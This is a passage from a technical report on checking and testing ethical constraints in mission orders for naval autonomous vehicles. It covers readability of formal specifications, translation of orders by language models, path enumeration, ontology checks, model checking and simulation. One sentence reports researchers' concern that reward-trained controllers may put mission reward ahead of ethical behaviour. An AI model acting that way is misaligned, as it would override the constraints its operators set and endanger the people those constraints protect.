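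Checking the orders for internal consistency does not solve the problem either. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots* gives the project's goal as confirming that orders approved by people are coherent, precise, unambiguous and free of contradictions. An order to search between 25 and 75 metres can meet all four criteria even if the officer who reads the file misunderstands what it permits.

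### Can people tell what a specification permits?

Engineers often recommend formal specifications, claiming that people can read them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this claim in *STL* with 62 adults. Some were volunteers from the general public, and others came from research groups in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems.

The task was a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red agents. Each participant saw the starting position and a set of constraints in signal temporal logic (STL). The participant then had to decide whether the constraints were valid (every plan that satisfied them would win), whether no plan could satisfy them, or whether they allowed a plan in which blue lost. An officer who approves mission orders similarly needs to know whether anything the orders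 permit could go badly, not just whether the mission can go well.

Participants learned the rules and the notation, practised with feedback, and then judged 30 cases each. They got 45 per cent right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent, though it would also have approved every dangerous specification.

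More often than not, the participants judged a specification valid, even when it let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An officer could make the same mistake by picturing the search going as he hopes and approving the orders because they allow it.

Putting the specification into English made no significant difference to participants' accuracy. They saw some specifications as formulas, some as English text with each condition on its own line, and some as decision trees, and they preferred the text. Familiarity with formal methods was associated with a modestly higher score. However, the 13 participants who counted as familiar were highly confident whether they were right or wrong, so asking an expert reviewer how sure he is would not reveal much about whether he is right.

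The experiment is a limited guide to naval practice because the participants were new to the task and lost only a small bonus for a wrong answer. With 62 people, the researchers could also have missed a small advantage of one format. They decline to apply their figures directly to checking real robots. An officer reviewing the search-and-sample mission can follow each branch from goal to goal, which is easier than what the participants had to do, but judging the combined effect of six constraints is much closer to their task. There is also little evidence that people can read such specifications. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed they can, and none had tested the claim on anyone except the authors.

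In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people understand linear temporal logic (LTL), which can express the order of events but not clock times. Over two years they ran three written surveys and one round in which participants talked through their reasoning. The participants were learners and researchers, so they had more relevant training than most participants in the capture-the-flag study. The participants translated English into formulas and formulas into English, and judged whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula.

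According to Siu and colleagues, who reanalysed part of the data, the participants made many mistakes when writing formulas but tended to do well when translating formulas into English. They sometimes left out "always" or "eventually", or added one where it did not belong. They also misunderstood "until", which means something different in logic than it usually does in conversation. If orders tell a vehicle to stay below 20 metres until it is clear of the shipping lane, an officer may expect it to come up afterwards. The usual LTL formula allows it to stay down, and is violated if the vehicle never clears the lane.

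Participants in the LTL study did better at judging single sequences than those in the capture-the-flag study did at judging whole specifications. Their training and having two possible answers instead of three may explain part of the gap. They had more trouble with sequences that broke the formula than with sequences that satisfied it. In one round, correct answers about sequences that broke the formula did not significantly outnumber incorrect ones.

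Earlier work on Z, another specification language, supports this. Siu and colleagues report a study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer in which students interpreted symbols correctly 89 per cent of the time, logical implications 79 per cent and incomplete operations 63 per cent. An officer who understands every line of the orders may still misjudge what they allow as a whole.

### Structured English

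A compromise between ordinary English and formulas is a restricted English that software can convert. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) uses sentences with fixed parts. Constraint 6, with the 30-second deadline and the exception for the partner vehicle, could take this form:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | In search mode |
| Condition | when a contact is too close and is not the partner |
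| Component | the vehicle shall |
| Timing | within 30 seconds |
| Response | satisfy "moving away" |

FRET selects a formula according to the combination of parts in the sentence and fills in the names. The same sentence always gives the same formula, so a writer cannot leave out an "always" by accident. FRET also explains each sentence in words and with a diagram, and the writer can try it on sample sequences.

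These explanations are necessary because small words have exact meanings in FRET. "When" refers to the moment a condition becomes true. Suppose a fishing boat comes within 1,000 metres, and the vehicle turns away after 10 seconds but turns back half a minute later, while the boat is still 900 metres off. The vehicle has satisfied the sentence, since it moved away once within the deadline. With "whenever", the duty continues for as long as the boat is too close. Few officers would notice the difference without being told.

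Structured English also relies on names that a programmer defines elsewhere. If the code defines "too close" as less than 100 metres instead of less than 1,000, the sentence and the formula still agree, but the vehicle will pass 150 metres from a diving boat. Reviewers need to see these definitions beside the sentence.

Structured English can make translation reliable without making a rule's consequences easier to see. This is a concern because English text did not help the capture-the-flag participants. Their text rendered formulas symbol by symbol, while FRET adds fixed sentence patterns and diagrams, so the result does not directly apply to FRET.

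### Translation by language models

A planner can write in ordinary English and have a language model produce the formula. The planner gives the model the sentence, the names of the quantities the vehicle can measure and a few worked examples. Some systems first replace names such as "area A" with placeholders, so that the model only has to produce the structure, and put the names back afterwards. A parser, a program that checks grammar, then rejects formulas that software couldn't read and returns them to the model for another attempt. Like AVCL's syntax check, the parser would accept a formula that says 75 metres when the planner wrote 50.

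Measured accuracy depends heavily on how researchers score the translations. The simplest method counts a translation as correct only if it matches a reference formula exactly. This is too harsh, because "always deep or far from the lane" and "never both shallow and near the lane" mean the same thing. Scoring by similar wording is too lenient, because a formula with one wrong digit scores almost perfectly. Software can avoid both problems by testing whether two LTL formulas are logically equivalent. For formulas with times and measurements, researchers may instead compare verdicts on many sample tracks, but this misses any error that no sample exposes. For example, the two versions of Goal 1 get the same verdicts if every sample track stays above 50 metres.

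A model can also score well on single sentences but much worse on complete orders. If it translated each constraint correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all six constraints right only about 74 per cent of the time (0.95^6 ≈ 0.74).

The errors that matter most are those that produce a sensible-looking formula. The table gives some that could arise from the search-and-sample orders.

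| Orders | Mistaken translation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| During Goals 1 to 4, stay 1,000 m from the lane or 20 m deep | Leaves out "During Goals 1 to 4" | The vehicle may be unable to surface at a recovery position near the lane |
| The same | Either always stay 1,000 m away or always stay 20 m deep | The vehicle may not pass under the lane and then come up far from it |
| Start to move away within 30 seconds | Be 1,000 m away within 30 seconds | A vehicle that moves at 2 m a second covers only 60 m in that time and cannot comply |
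| The same | Move away for 30 seconds | The vehicle may turn back while the boat is still there |
| Keep position error within acceptable limits | Keep position error within 10 m | The vehicle obeys a number that nobody chose |

People make some of these errors too, as the LTL study found. The invented 10 metres is especially troublesome because it makes the translation look more exact than the original, and a reviewer may mistake the number for an expert's decision. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes with scope and timing, but the words "acceptable limits" still don't specify what the planner would accept, so the model should ask instead of guessing.

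A simple program can help by listing every number in the file that does not appear in the approved text. It would flag the 10 metres here and the 75 metres in the NPS example. It would also raise some false alarms, such as when one version gives half a minute and the other 30 seconds, but a person can clear those quickly.

Planners can also ask for several independent translations and compare them. If two translations disagree, the sentence is probably ambiguous, or one of them is wrong. Agreement is less informative, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistake.

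### Reviewing the orders before approval

Whether a person or a program writes the file, the officer needs a way to check whether it permits what he intended. He can start with a plain-language description that software generates from the finished file. The software should not have access to the original orders, because a language model given them may repeat "25 to 50 metres" even though the file contains 75. A program with fixed sentence templates is safer for the numbers, though the result reads less smoothly.

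Participants in the LTL study tended to do well when they translated formulas into English themselves, which gives this step some support. An officer who compares a generated description with what he ordered should also catch wrong numbers and missing clauses. But the capture-the-flag study gives little reason to expect that he will see from the description what the constraints allow in combination.

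Example tracks can help with that. Siu and colleagues recommend showing people sample executions alongside a specification, but did not test whether this works. Results in the LTL study were better for single sequences, which is indirect evidence that a concrete case is easier to judge. The examples have to be well chosen. Suppose a model has translated constraint 4 as "always far from the lane, or always deep".

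| Track | Constraint 4 as intended | Mistaken translation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays 1,500 m from the lane at a depth of 10 m | Allowed | Allowed |
| Passes under the lane at 30 m, then rises to 10 m when 1,500 m away | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Passes 600 m from the lane at a depth of 12 m | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Only the second track reveals the error, so an officer who saw only the other two would conclude that the translation was correct. If there are two candidate translations, software can search for a track on which they disagree and show it to the officer. If there is only one, the planner should choose tracks close to each limit and tracks that change partway through, because these are most likely to expose mistakes in thresholds and scope.

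An officer who is shown the correct verdicts might not have been able to predict them. He should therefore also classify some new tracks as allowed or forbidden before he sees the software's verdicts. For Goal 1, one track could show the vehicle searching at 60 metres. If the officer had ordered a maximum of 50, he would mark the track as forbidden and the software would report that the file allows it, exposing the mismatch before launch.

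A disagreement may mean that the officer misread the orders or that the file is faulty, and he should not approve the orders until he knows which. About half the tracks should break a constraint, because otherwise an officer who marks nearly everything as allowed will get a good score. Siu and colleagues suggest another way to counter this bias, by showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid. The officer could compare the 50-metre and 75-metre versions side by side and pick the one he meant.

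The case for this test rests mainly on the finding that confidence is a poor guide to understanding, not on evidence that classifying tracks prevents accidents. A navy could collect such evidence cheaply by planting errors in training orders. Half the officers would only read the orders, the other half would also classify tracks, and the navy would compare how many planted errors each group found.

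The approval should leave a record. In 2020 Brutzman and colleagues proposed protecting mission messages with digital signatures and encryption, and considered adding a blockchain, a shared ledger that makes later changes detectable. A digital signature is a code that anyone can check against the file and the signer's public key. The check would fail if somebody changed 50 to 75 after the officer signed. The ledger could also provide evidence of whether and in what order messages arrived, which matters if the officer later sends a correction.

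Digital signatures are a mature technology, so this step has the firmest technical basis. But a signature covers only the file that the officer signed. If a converter then translates that file into the vehicle's own commands, an error in those commands leaves the original signature valid. The person responsible for the conversion should therefore sign the converted file as well. The record should identify the versions of the converter and of each behaviour that the orders use, and include the tracks the officer classified and his answers. If the vehicle later collides with a submarine at 70 metres, an investigator could find out whether the officer approved that depth, misunderstood the file or was never shown the number.

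## Checking the orders for errors before simulation

A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the file since the officer approved it, but the file may already have contained errors. A computer can find many of them in seconds, before anyone builds a simulation. From easiest to hardest, the checks determine whether software can read the file, whether its goals connect properly, whether the vehicle can carry them out, whether the constraints can all hold at once, and whether a constraint is missing.

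A syntax check finds misspelt labels, missing required fields and words where a number belongs. XML Schema can also require that every goal named in a branch exists, so a branch to "Goal 9" in a five-goal mission would fail the check. But it cannot find a forgotten branch in an AVCL file, because AVCL treats a missing successor as the end of the mission. If the planner writes out every ending as "mission complete" or "mission aborted", any blank must be an error.

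### Following every path

Once the file is readable, somebody has to check where its branches lead. The top level of the NPS design chooses each goal based only on the outcome of the previous one, so a person or a program can follow every possible run from launch to finish. Either can count the runs by working backwards from the end, since the number of ways to continue from a goal is the sum of the ways to continue from each of its successors.

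| Goal | Ways to continue with success and failure | Ways to continue with exceptions added |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 |
| 3 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 |
| 2 | 8 + 2 = 10 | 27 + 3 + 9 = 39 |
| 1 | 10 + 8 = 18 | 39 + 27 + 9 = 75 |

Adding exceptions therefore raises the number of runs from 18 to 75. This count assumes that an exception in Goal 2 or 3 sends the vehicle to Goal 4, just as an exception in Goal 1 does. If the planner chose other destinations later in the mission for those two branches, the total would be between 51 and 93.

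An officer who spent two minutes on each run would need two and a half hours for all 75. He could test all 15 branches (five goals with three outcomes each) in six well-chosen runs, but the full set is still worth following because some problems appear only in a whole sequence. In one run, for example, the vehicle fails to search area A, fails to search area B, fails to meet the second vehicle and returns safely. Each branch is sensible on its own, but the orders record the mission as complete.

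Checking larger missions requires a computer. A mission with ten goals in a row, each with three outcomes that all lead to the next goal, has only 30 branches but 59,049 possible runs. According to the Naval Postgraduate School, the programmer Jon Cefalu demonstrated a Python program in December 2020 that goes through all the variations of an AVCL mission and detects loops.

The group has also used exhaustive checking for a real vehicle, Aries, the larger successor to Phoenix. Brutzman and colleagues reported in 2020 that the Aries researchers had proved the vehicle's missions were programmed correctly by going through all possible outcomes. Aries carried no ethical constraints, so this is evidence that the method works for checking the order of tasks, but not for checking constraints such as keeping away from fishing boats.

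Following all 75 runs proves that every outcome the vehicle can report has a planned next step, but not that the reports are true. The top level relies on these reports alone, as Brutzman and colleagues noted in 2013. If weed covers the sonar and the vehicle reports a successful search, it is still following a run that the officer approved, even though it has searched nothing.

A program can also test whether the vehicle can reach a dangerous goal without passing a required checkpoint. It deletes the checkpoint from a copy of the orders and looks for any remaining path to the goal. In the safer version of the hospital-ship mission, this test would have found the faulty link that leads straight from "Move to Threat" to the attack. The link bypasses the classification and the human checkpoint, so a simpler search for goals that the vehicle can never reach would also have found the fault.

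### Missions that need loops

The NPS group's later missions made its ban on top-level loops hard to keep. In the pirate mission, the vehicle may have to warn the boats and watch them repeatedly, and nobody knows in advance how many warnings it will need. In 2020 Brutzman and colleagues concluded from this mission that loops are necessary, with human checkpoints to help avoid a deadlock, in which the mission waits forever. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) allows loops if the orders include time-outs that make sure the mission finishes.

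The 2020 report lists seven kinds of condition that could end a loop. They differ in how much assurance they give.

| Condition | Example in the pirate mission | Does it guarantee an end? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of repetitions | Five warnings | Yes, if each repetition ends |
| Deadline | 40 minutes after the first warning | Yes |
| Low power | Just enough fuel left to return | Yes, eventually |
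| Diminishing returns | No reaction to the last three warnings | No |
| Damage or software failure | The loudspeaker stops working | No |
| Interference with operations | A friendly helicopter enters the area | No |
| Human order | The commander recalls the vehicle | No, and the order needs a working link |

The time limit has to cover the whole loop, not just each goal. If the vehicle has one minute to give a warning and five minutes to watch the boats, it could meet both limits on every pass and still repeat the loop until its fuel ran out. One way to limit the loop is to make the deadline a constraint on both goals, so that the vehicle reports an exception when time runs out. The exception branch of each goal must then lead out of the loop to somewhere safe. If it led to the attack, the vehicle could open fire merely because the commander was slow to answer.

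Loops also make the runs much harder to count. If each pass can continue in two ways, ten passes produce 1,024 different sequences before the rest of the mission begins. The top level keeps no record of earlier passes, so an officer can check the branches of one pass and the exits instead of every sequence. He then has to trust the tactical level's clock or counter.

Brutzman and colleagues left the precise wording of these conditions in AVCL to future work. Until planners can write them in a standard form, a program that finds a loop cannot easily tell whether the loop's limit is adequate.

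### A logical model of the mission

The NPS group also checks missions with its Mission Execution Ontology (MEO), a set of 28 rules that define a valid mission and the vehicles able to perform it. The group wrote the MEO in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard language for describing kinds of things and the relations between them. Software converts each AVCL file into short statements, such as "Goal 2 is next after Goal 1 on success". A program called a reasoner then derives the logical consequences of these statements and the rules.

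| Rule | Meaning in the search-and-sample mission |
|---|---|
| A mission starts with exactly one goal | The vehicle must not have both Goal 1 and Goal 3 as its start |
| A goal has at most one successor for each outcome | Failure in Goal 1 cannot lead to both Goal 3 and Goal 4 |
| A goal cannot follow itself, directly or through other goals | Goal 4 must not lead back to Goal 3 |
| A constraint on the mission applies to every goal in it | Constraint 5, on detecting vessels, covers all five goals |
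| A vehicle can perform a mission only if it can identify every constraint | A vehicle that cannot measure its distance from boats is unsuitable |

The rule about successors sets a maximum of one but no minimum, so a forgotten branch satisfies it.

The last rule in the table addresses a serious danger, since a vehicle that cannot recognise a violation will never report one. The MEO works out what a vehicle can identify from its equipment:

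hasFeature ∘ canTest ⊑ canIdentify

Under one rule, a vehicle can identify a constraint if it has a feature, such as a sonar, that can test the constraint. A similar rule compares the vehicle's features with the requirements of each goal, such as the water sampler needed for Goal 2.

Somebody still has to declare that the sonar can test constraint 6, and this declaration does not include the sonar's range. A sonar with a range of 1,000 metres can detect a boat at the limit, but too late for the vehicle to turn away. By the earlier calculation, the sonar needs a range of at least 1,400 metres if the boat is approaching at 5 metres a second.

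Simple arithmetic can fill some of these gaps. In the group's 2017 draft, area A measures 500 by 3,000 metres. A vehicle that searches it in five parallel lines travels about 15 kilometres, which takes 7,500 seconds at 2 metres a second. If the planner allowed 6,000 seconds for the goal, the vehicle could not finish in time. A program can also add up the time limits along the longest run and compare the total with the battery life.

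### What the ontology language cannot express

The group had trouble writing the rule in OWL that a vehicle must be able to identify every constraint. It wanted the reasoner to examine all six constraints and conclude that a vehicle is suitable only if it can identify each of them. The reverse inference is much easier to express in OWL. If somebody states that a vehicle can perform the mission, the reasoner infers that the vehicle can identify all the constraints.

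A mistake has very different results under these two directions. Suppose a planner assigns a vehicle without a sonar to the mission and marks it as suitable. The planner expects an error message, but under the easier rule, the reasoner may instead add the statement that this vehicle can identify constraint 6.

The reasoner can do this because OWL makes an open-world assumption, treating a missing fact as unknown rather than false. The file does not mention a sonar, but the vehicle might have one. This assumption is sensible for the World Wide Web, where no page contains everything, but bad for an equipment check, where a device missing from the list should count as missing from the vehicle.

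OWL also allows two names to refer to the same thing. If a mission can have only one starting goal and a file marks both Goal 1 and Goal 3 as the start, the reasoner may infer that they are the same goal. The planner has to declare that all the goals are different before the reasoner can report a contradiction.

Another problem was that the standard form of OWL could not fully express the ban on loops. OWL can express that nothing may have a certain relation to itself. It can also express that a relation carries along a chain, so that if Goal 2 follows Goal 1 and Goal 3 follows Goal 2, then Goal 3 follows Goal 1. But the standard form does not allow both rules for the same relation, because its designers wanted to guarantee that a reasoner always reaches an answer. The group could forbid a goal from leading directly back to itself, but not a loop from Goal 3 to Goal 4 and back, so it left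 such loops to separate software.

The MEO also handles unreachable goals only partly. The group could state that every goal the vehicle can reach belongs to the mission, but it had no direct way to state that the vehicle can reach every goal in the mission. The second statement would expose the bypassed checkpoint in the hospital-ship file.

These are mainly limits of OWL, and other tools avoid many of them. Brutzman and colleagues were exploring SHACL, a language for checking whether data has the required form. A SHACL check can count the starting goals in a file and report an error if it finds two or none. Database-style queries can also check for missing items.

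### The queries run on the naval missions

The Naval Postgraduate School publishes four queries with their results. One lists the relations in the MEO, and the other three run on the four naval missions, including both versions of the hospital-ship decoy.

| Query | Result |
|---|---|
| Goal branches | A list of all goals with their descriptions and successors |
| Initial goal | The goal with which the mission starts |
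| Goal follows itself | Any goal that is part of a loop |

Only the loop query tests for a fault, while the others produce lists in which a person may notice one. For example, the list of branches for the hospital-ship mission includes the faulty link, but a reader has to spot it. Build scripts rerun the queries whenever somebody changes the files. This is good practice because a correction in one place often causes an error in another, but the scripts can only catch errors for which somebody has written a query.

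Brutzman and colleagues claim more than these queries support. They write that the MEO can validate that the vehicles comply with the constraints in every possible execution of a mission. But they leave the conditions for a violation outside the model, to be described in text and diagrams for developers and commanders. Without a distance for constraint 6, a reasoner cannot rule out a run in which the vehicle passes too close to a boat. At most, it can confirm that somebody has declared the vehicle able to identify the constraint and that the orders have a branch for the exception.

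### Conflicts between constraints

Orders may be impossible to follow even if they are well formed and the vehicle is suitable. Brutzman and colleagues assume that the mission plan has already resolved any competing ethical priorities, so the MEO does not check for conflicts. Tools for SLEEC rules check for them by searching for a situation in which the vehicle cannot obey every rule in time.

Suppose the planner writes two rules for Goal 2. If a boat comes too close, the vehicle must start to move away within 30 seconds. If it has started to take a sample, it must not move for 10 minutes, because movement would damage the sampling tube. Each rule is reasonable, and they are compatible as long as no boat appears. But if a boat comes too close 2 minutes after sampling begins, the vehicle must start to move within 30 seconds and also stay still for another 8 minutes. The same conflict arises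 if a boat comes too close at any time in the first nine and a half minutes of sampling.

A checker can report such a sequence of events to the planner, who then decides what to change. Dividing the sampling into 20-second steps would remove the conflict if the vehicle checks for boats between steps and postpones the next step when it finds one, because it could then finish the current step and still move in time. If the sampler cannot work in steps, the planner has to decide whether to risk the tube or risk being too close to the boat. This should be an easy decision because the tube is only equipment, but the vehicle cannot make it unless it is in the orders.

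The tools also check for redundant rules, which add nothing to what the other rules require. A rule to move away within 60 seconds is redundant if the 30-second rule has the same trigger and exceptions. Redundancy is harmless in itself but may indicate a mistake. Perhaps somebody meant the 60-second rule only for sailing boats and forgot to include that condition.

Some constraints conflict only in certain places. Constraints 4 and 6 are compatible as written, since a vehicle in the open sea can keep its distance from both the shipping lane and any boats. They conflict in the earlier example, where the vehicle is in 18 metres of water with the lane on one side and a boat on the other. To find this case, a checker needs the depth chart as well as the wording of the rules. It could then mark every part of area A where the vehicle has nowhere to go if a boat approaches.

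Orders for different vehicles may also conflict. In the sailor-overboard mission, several drones may arrive at the same place at the same time. Brutzman and colleagues propose using military planning tools to check whether groups of orders interfere with each other. A common format makes this easier, because a program can compare the areas, altitudes and times of all the drones. The program could not detect such a conflict in the file *SailorOverboard.xml*, because the file gives no altitude for watching the sailor.

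### Finding missing constraints

Omissions are harder to find than other errors. The simplest way to find them is to make a table of which constraints apply to which goals and look for blanks.

| Constraint | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Goal 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Position | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Safety equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Mission systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
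| 4. Shipping lanes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| 5. Detection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Contacts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

The blanks for constraint 3 make sense because the vehicle no longer needs its sampler after Goal 3. Those for constraints 4 and 6 are more worrying because, on the way home, the vehicle can travel along a shipping lane at a depth of 10 metres or pass 50 metres from a fishing boat without violating any constraint. Constraint 5 still requires it to be able to detect the boat, but no constraint requires it to keep away. All 75 runs end with Goal 5, so they all have this gap.

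The group may have left the blanks because a vehicle cannot surface beside a recovery ship while staying 20 metres deep or 1,000 metres from every vessel. But this conflict arises only in the last part of the journey. The planner could split Goal 5 into a trip home, with both constraints in force, and a final approach, with an exception for the recovery ship. If every outcome of the trip home led to the final approach, the number of runs would rise from 75 to 225. That is more work for the officer who rehearses them, but without the split, other vessels would be unprotected during the whole return.

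A program can find such gaps by looking for any goal in which the vehicle moves but has no duty to avoid contacts. For this mission, the program would return Goal 5. For *SailorOverboard.xml*, it would return every goal that involves movement, because the file has no constraint element. The project page leaves queries for missing ethical constraints to future work.

The MEO in its present form would not catch a mission with no constraints, because it allows a mission to have "0 or more". Changing the minimum to one would not solve the problem either. Under the open-world assumption, the reasoner would infer that the mission has a constraint that nobody has mentioned yet. Brutzman and colleagues describe this general difficulty, in which a restriction meant to limit the model adds unknown things to it instead. A check for missing constraints therefore has to treat the file as complete.

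Somebody must also decide in advance which constraints each type of mission needs. A navy could keep a list for each type, built from earlier missions and from checklists such as the one by Stumborg and colleagues. A mission near a fishing port might require an entry for nets, even if the planner only records there that they asked the local fishermen and found none. Without such a list, the table has no row for nets, so there is no blank to show that the entry is missing.

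### Can anyone prove that a rule-based controller is correct?

All these checks are easiest when the vehicle follows a short list of goals. Since its experience with Phoenix, the NPS group has argued against letting a controller reason from general rules at the top level, because nobody can prove such a controller correct. By 2022 the group had also rejected Prolog for validating missions, because Prolog queries may be undecidable, meaning no program is guaranteed to answer them.

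Undecidability means that no program can check every possible set of rules, but a program may easily check a particular set. Although the group's orders for the search-and-sample mission were written in Prolog, a person could still work through every run because the mission had only five goals. Similarly, a controller that chooses its actions based on six yes-or-no constraints and five goals can face at most 320 combinations (2⁶ × 5), which a computer can examine in less than a second.

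A model checker is a program that can find errors in the orders by exploring every state a system can reach and testing whether a stated property always holds. If the property fails, the checker reports a sequence of events that leads to the failure. Computer scientists have applied this method to a prototype agent that ranks its options by ethical principles. They verified that the agent behaves unethically only when none of its other available options is more ethical.

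A small example shows how such a proof works. Suppose a boat approaches the underwater vehicle, whose controller can choose from three plans. The vehicle can dive and wait, which breaks no constraint but gives up the search. It can turn towards the shipping lane, which breaks constraint 4, or hold its course, which breaks constraint 6. The planner has ranked constraint 6 above constraint 4. Each plan may or may not be possible at a given moment, so there are eight cases.

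| Plans available | Number of cases | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Diving, with or without the others | 4 | Dive and wait |
| Turning, with or without holding course, but not diving | 2 | Turn towards the lane |
| Only holding course | 1 | Hold course |
| None | 1 | Not specified |

If a programmer mistakenly reversed the ranking of the two constraints, the controller would still choose correctly in every case except the one where it can turn or hold course but cannot dive. A tester who tried three of the eight cases at random would have a 5 in 8 chance of missing the error, while a model checker would always find it. The model checker could also reveal that the rules do not cover the case where no plan is available.

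Some rule systems can therefore be proved correct, including many small enough for the missions that the NPS group describes. The claim that nobody can prove rule-based control correct is too strong, although it is true of some other systems. Model checkers can still run out of time or memory on large systems. Forty yes-or-no conditions, for example, have about 1.1 trillion combinations, although a model checker can often treat large groups of states together.

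A proof about rules has the same weakness as the count of 75 runs. The model checker shows that the controller chooses the best plan according to the information it has. If the controller incorrectly rates diving as safe because its chart leaves out a wreck, it will dive, and the proof will still be valid. Both approaches still require tests of the sensors and the tactical software.

The group's better argument is that officers can understand goals more easily than rules. Model checking does not solve this problem with rules, because an officer would have to trust a proof he probably cannot read, of a property someone else stated. But goals lose this advantage as the list grows, and the hospital-ship file shows that even the list's designer can overlook a wrong branch.

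The group's position has also shifted in this direction. Brutzman and colleagues describe answer set programming, a form of logic programming that searches for sets of facts consistent with given rules, as a possibly tractable way to reason about rich ethical constraints, but they caution that its detail may make it harder for commanders to understand. They are more critical of controllers that learn from numerical rewards, because such a controller may put the reward for completing its mission ahead of ethical behaviour, and its behaviour is even harder to prove correct. Their objection is strongest for trained neural networks, which have no short list of rules for an officer to read or a model checker to work through.

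## Testing the constraints in simulation

Engineers can't prove a trained neural network or a complicated search behaviour correct by reading it, so they have to run the software and see what it does. Testing at sea is slow and expensive, and it endangers the people the constraints are meant to protect. In a simulator, a vehicle can meet thousands of fishing boats without risk to anyone.

### What a constraint test needs

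Suppose a team wants to know whether the underwater vehicle obeys constraint 6, which keeps it 1,000 metres from the vessels it detects.

| Part of the test | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle model | Calculates how the vehicle moves | Top speed of 2 m a second |
| Sensor errors | Give the vehicle's software imperfect readings | Sonar range wrong by up to 100 m; 1 vessel in 20 missed |
| Other traffic | Moves the other vessels | Fishing boats that stop, turn and set nets |
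| Monitor | Reads the trace, the time-stamped record of the run, and calculates whether the constraint held | Smallest true distance to a detected vessel, minus 1,000 m |
| Pass rule | Says which results are good enough | No violation in 2,995 runs |

The test should run the same software that will go to sea, with the simulator supplying its sensor readings. *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* (Pedersen, Glomsrud and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype that connects a simulator to a ship's navigation system in this way. The prototype generates encounters with other ships and automatically scores each run for safety and for compliance with the collision regulations. Scoring must be automatic because thousands of runs are too many for people to watch.

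The simulator has the true position of every boat, so the monitor can judge the vehicle's own reports as well as its track.

| | Vehicle reports an exception | Vehicle reports no exception |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint broken or about to be | Correct | Missed violation |
| Constraint not at risk | False alarm | Correct |

Missed violations are the most dangerous result in the NPS design because its top level acts only on what the vehicle reports. The monitor should also record the closest approach to any vessel, whether or not the vehicle detected it. Otherwise, a vehicle that failed to detect a diving boat would get a perfect score on constraint 6.

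A monitor can also allow for errors in the vehicle model by giving a range for the robustness instead of a single number. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025) describes a simulator with such a monitor.

The team has to set the pass rule before it sees any results. Otherwise, if it finds a violation in run 1,847, it will be tempted to blame the simulator and ignore that run. If the simulator is at fault, the team should repair it and repeat all the runs. Only trials with real hardware can settle whether the simulator resembles the sea closely enough.

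### Rehearsal and physics-based simulation

An officer can rehearse the search-and-sample mission in the NPS group's Prolog program without most of these parts, by typing in how each goal ended. This tests the branches but not whether the vehicle would detect a boat, because the officer supplies information that the sonar and tactical software would have to provide. In a physics-based simulation, the software has to determine the outcome from simulated readings.

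Most of the runs that the group has described are rehearsals.

| Run | Who or what supplies the outcomes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Search-and-sample mission in Prolog | A person | Branches between goals |
| Cell-by-cell search of area A in Prolog | A person | Steps within Goal 1 |
| Search-and-sample mission in COMBATXXI | A person | Whether the orders run the same way in other software |
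| Sailor-overboard mission in Prolog or Lisp | A person | Branches between eight phases |
| Python program of 2020 | The program, which tries every variation | Branches and loops |
| Missions in the AUV Workbench | Simulated vehicle | Route planning and search patterns |

In the cell-by-cell search, a person typed in whether the vehicle could move forward, whether it had found its target and whether it could back up. The group published three of these runs, one ending in success, one in failure and one in an exception. In the third, the person reported the exception at the first step, so the run shows how the program passes such a report upwards but not what would cause a vehicle to make one.

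COMBATXXI is a combat simulation that the US Army and Marine Corps use for analysis. The group rebuilt the search-and-sample mission in it, using Python, and repeated two of the Prolog runs, one with an exception at every goal it reached and one with five successes. The results agreed with the Prolog runs, but a person again answered the questions, so the agreement is evidence about the orders and the program that executes them, not about a vehicle.

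The group also replaced the person with a simulated robot that exchanges messages with the Prolog program. In one of the published logs, an exception ends Goal 1, Goal 4 succeeds, and another exception during the return aborts the mission. The log doesn't include any distances or show which constraint ended Goal 1, so a reader cannot tell whether the vehicle was right to stop.

The AUV Workbench comes closest to a real constraint test. It combines a physical model of an underwater vehicle and its surroundings with a three-dimensional display. The group's first vehicle, Phoenix, had thrusters across its body that let it manoeuvre almost like a helicopter, so the group could debug it in a tank. The larger Aries lacked these thrusters, so the group developed the Workbench to test its mission software on a model instead.

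In one Workbench run, the orders included areas to avoid. The tactical software planned a route to the search area that avoided them, then worked out a search pattern and followed it, without anyone typing in the result. Because the orders gave the position of every area, the run tested planning but not detection. It is good evidence that the software can obey a constraint such as number 4, on shipping lanes, but very little evidence that it can obey number 6, where the vehicle has to find the boats itself. In 2020 Brutzman and colleagues described the Workbench as recently restored and still being debugged.

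According to the Naval Postgraduate School, Jon Cefalu, who demonstrated the Python program, also connected the pirate mission to AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used the language model GPT-3. The game's replies were interesting and occasionally outlandish. A language model could usefully suggest events that the planner forgot, such as pirates surrendering. But its replies don't follow the physics of boats, and how often it suggests an event doesn't show how often that event happens.

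The group's descriptions of these runs do not include violation rates. A rate would be meaningless for the rehearsals, since the person at the keyboard decides how often a constraint fails. The Workbench could produce a meaningful rate, but only from many runs with varied traffic. The Naval Postgraduate School listed this as future work in 2020, calling for "massive testing" of whether vehicles can follow both orders and constraints in physically realistic virtual environments. Brutzman and colleagues also suggested adding tests with expected results to AVCL, so that each mission could include its own checks.

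### Choosing the situations

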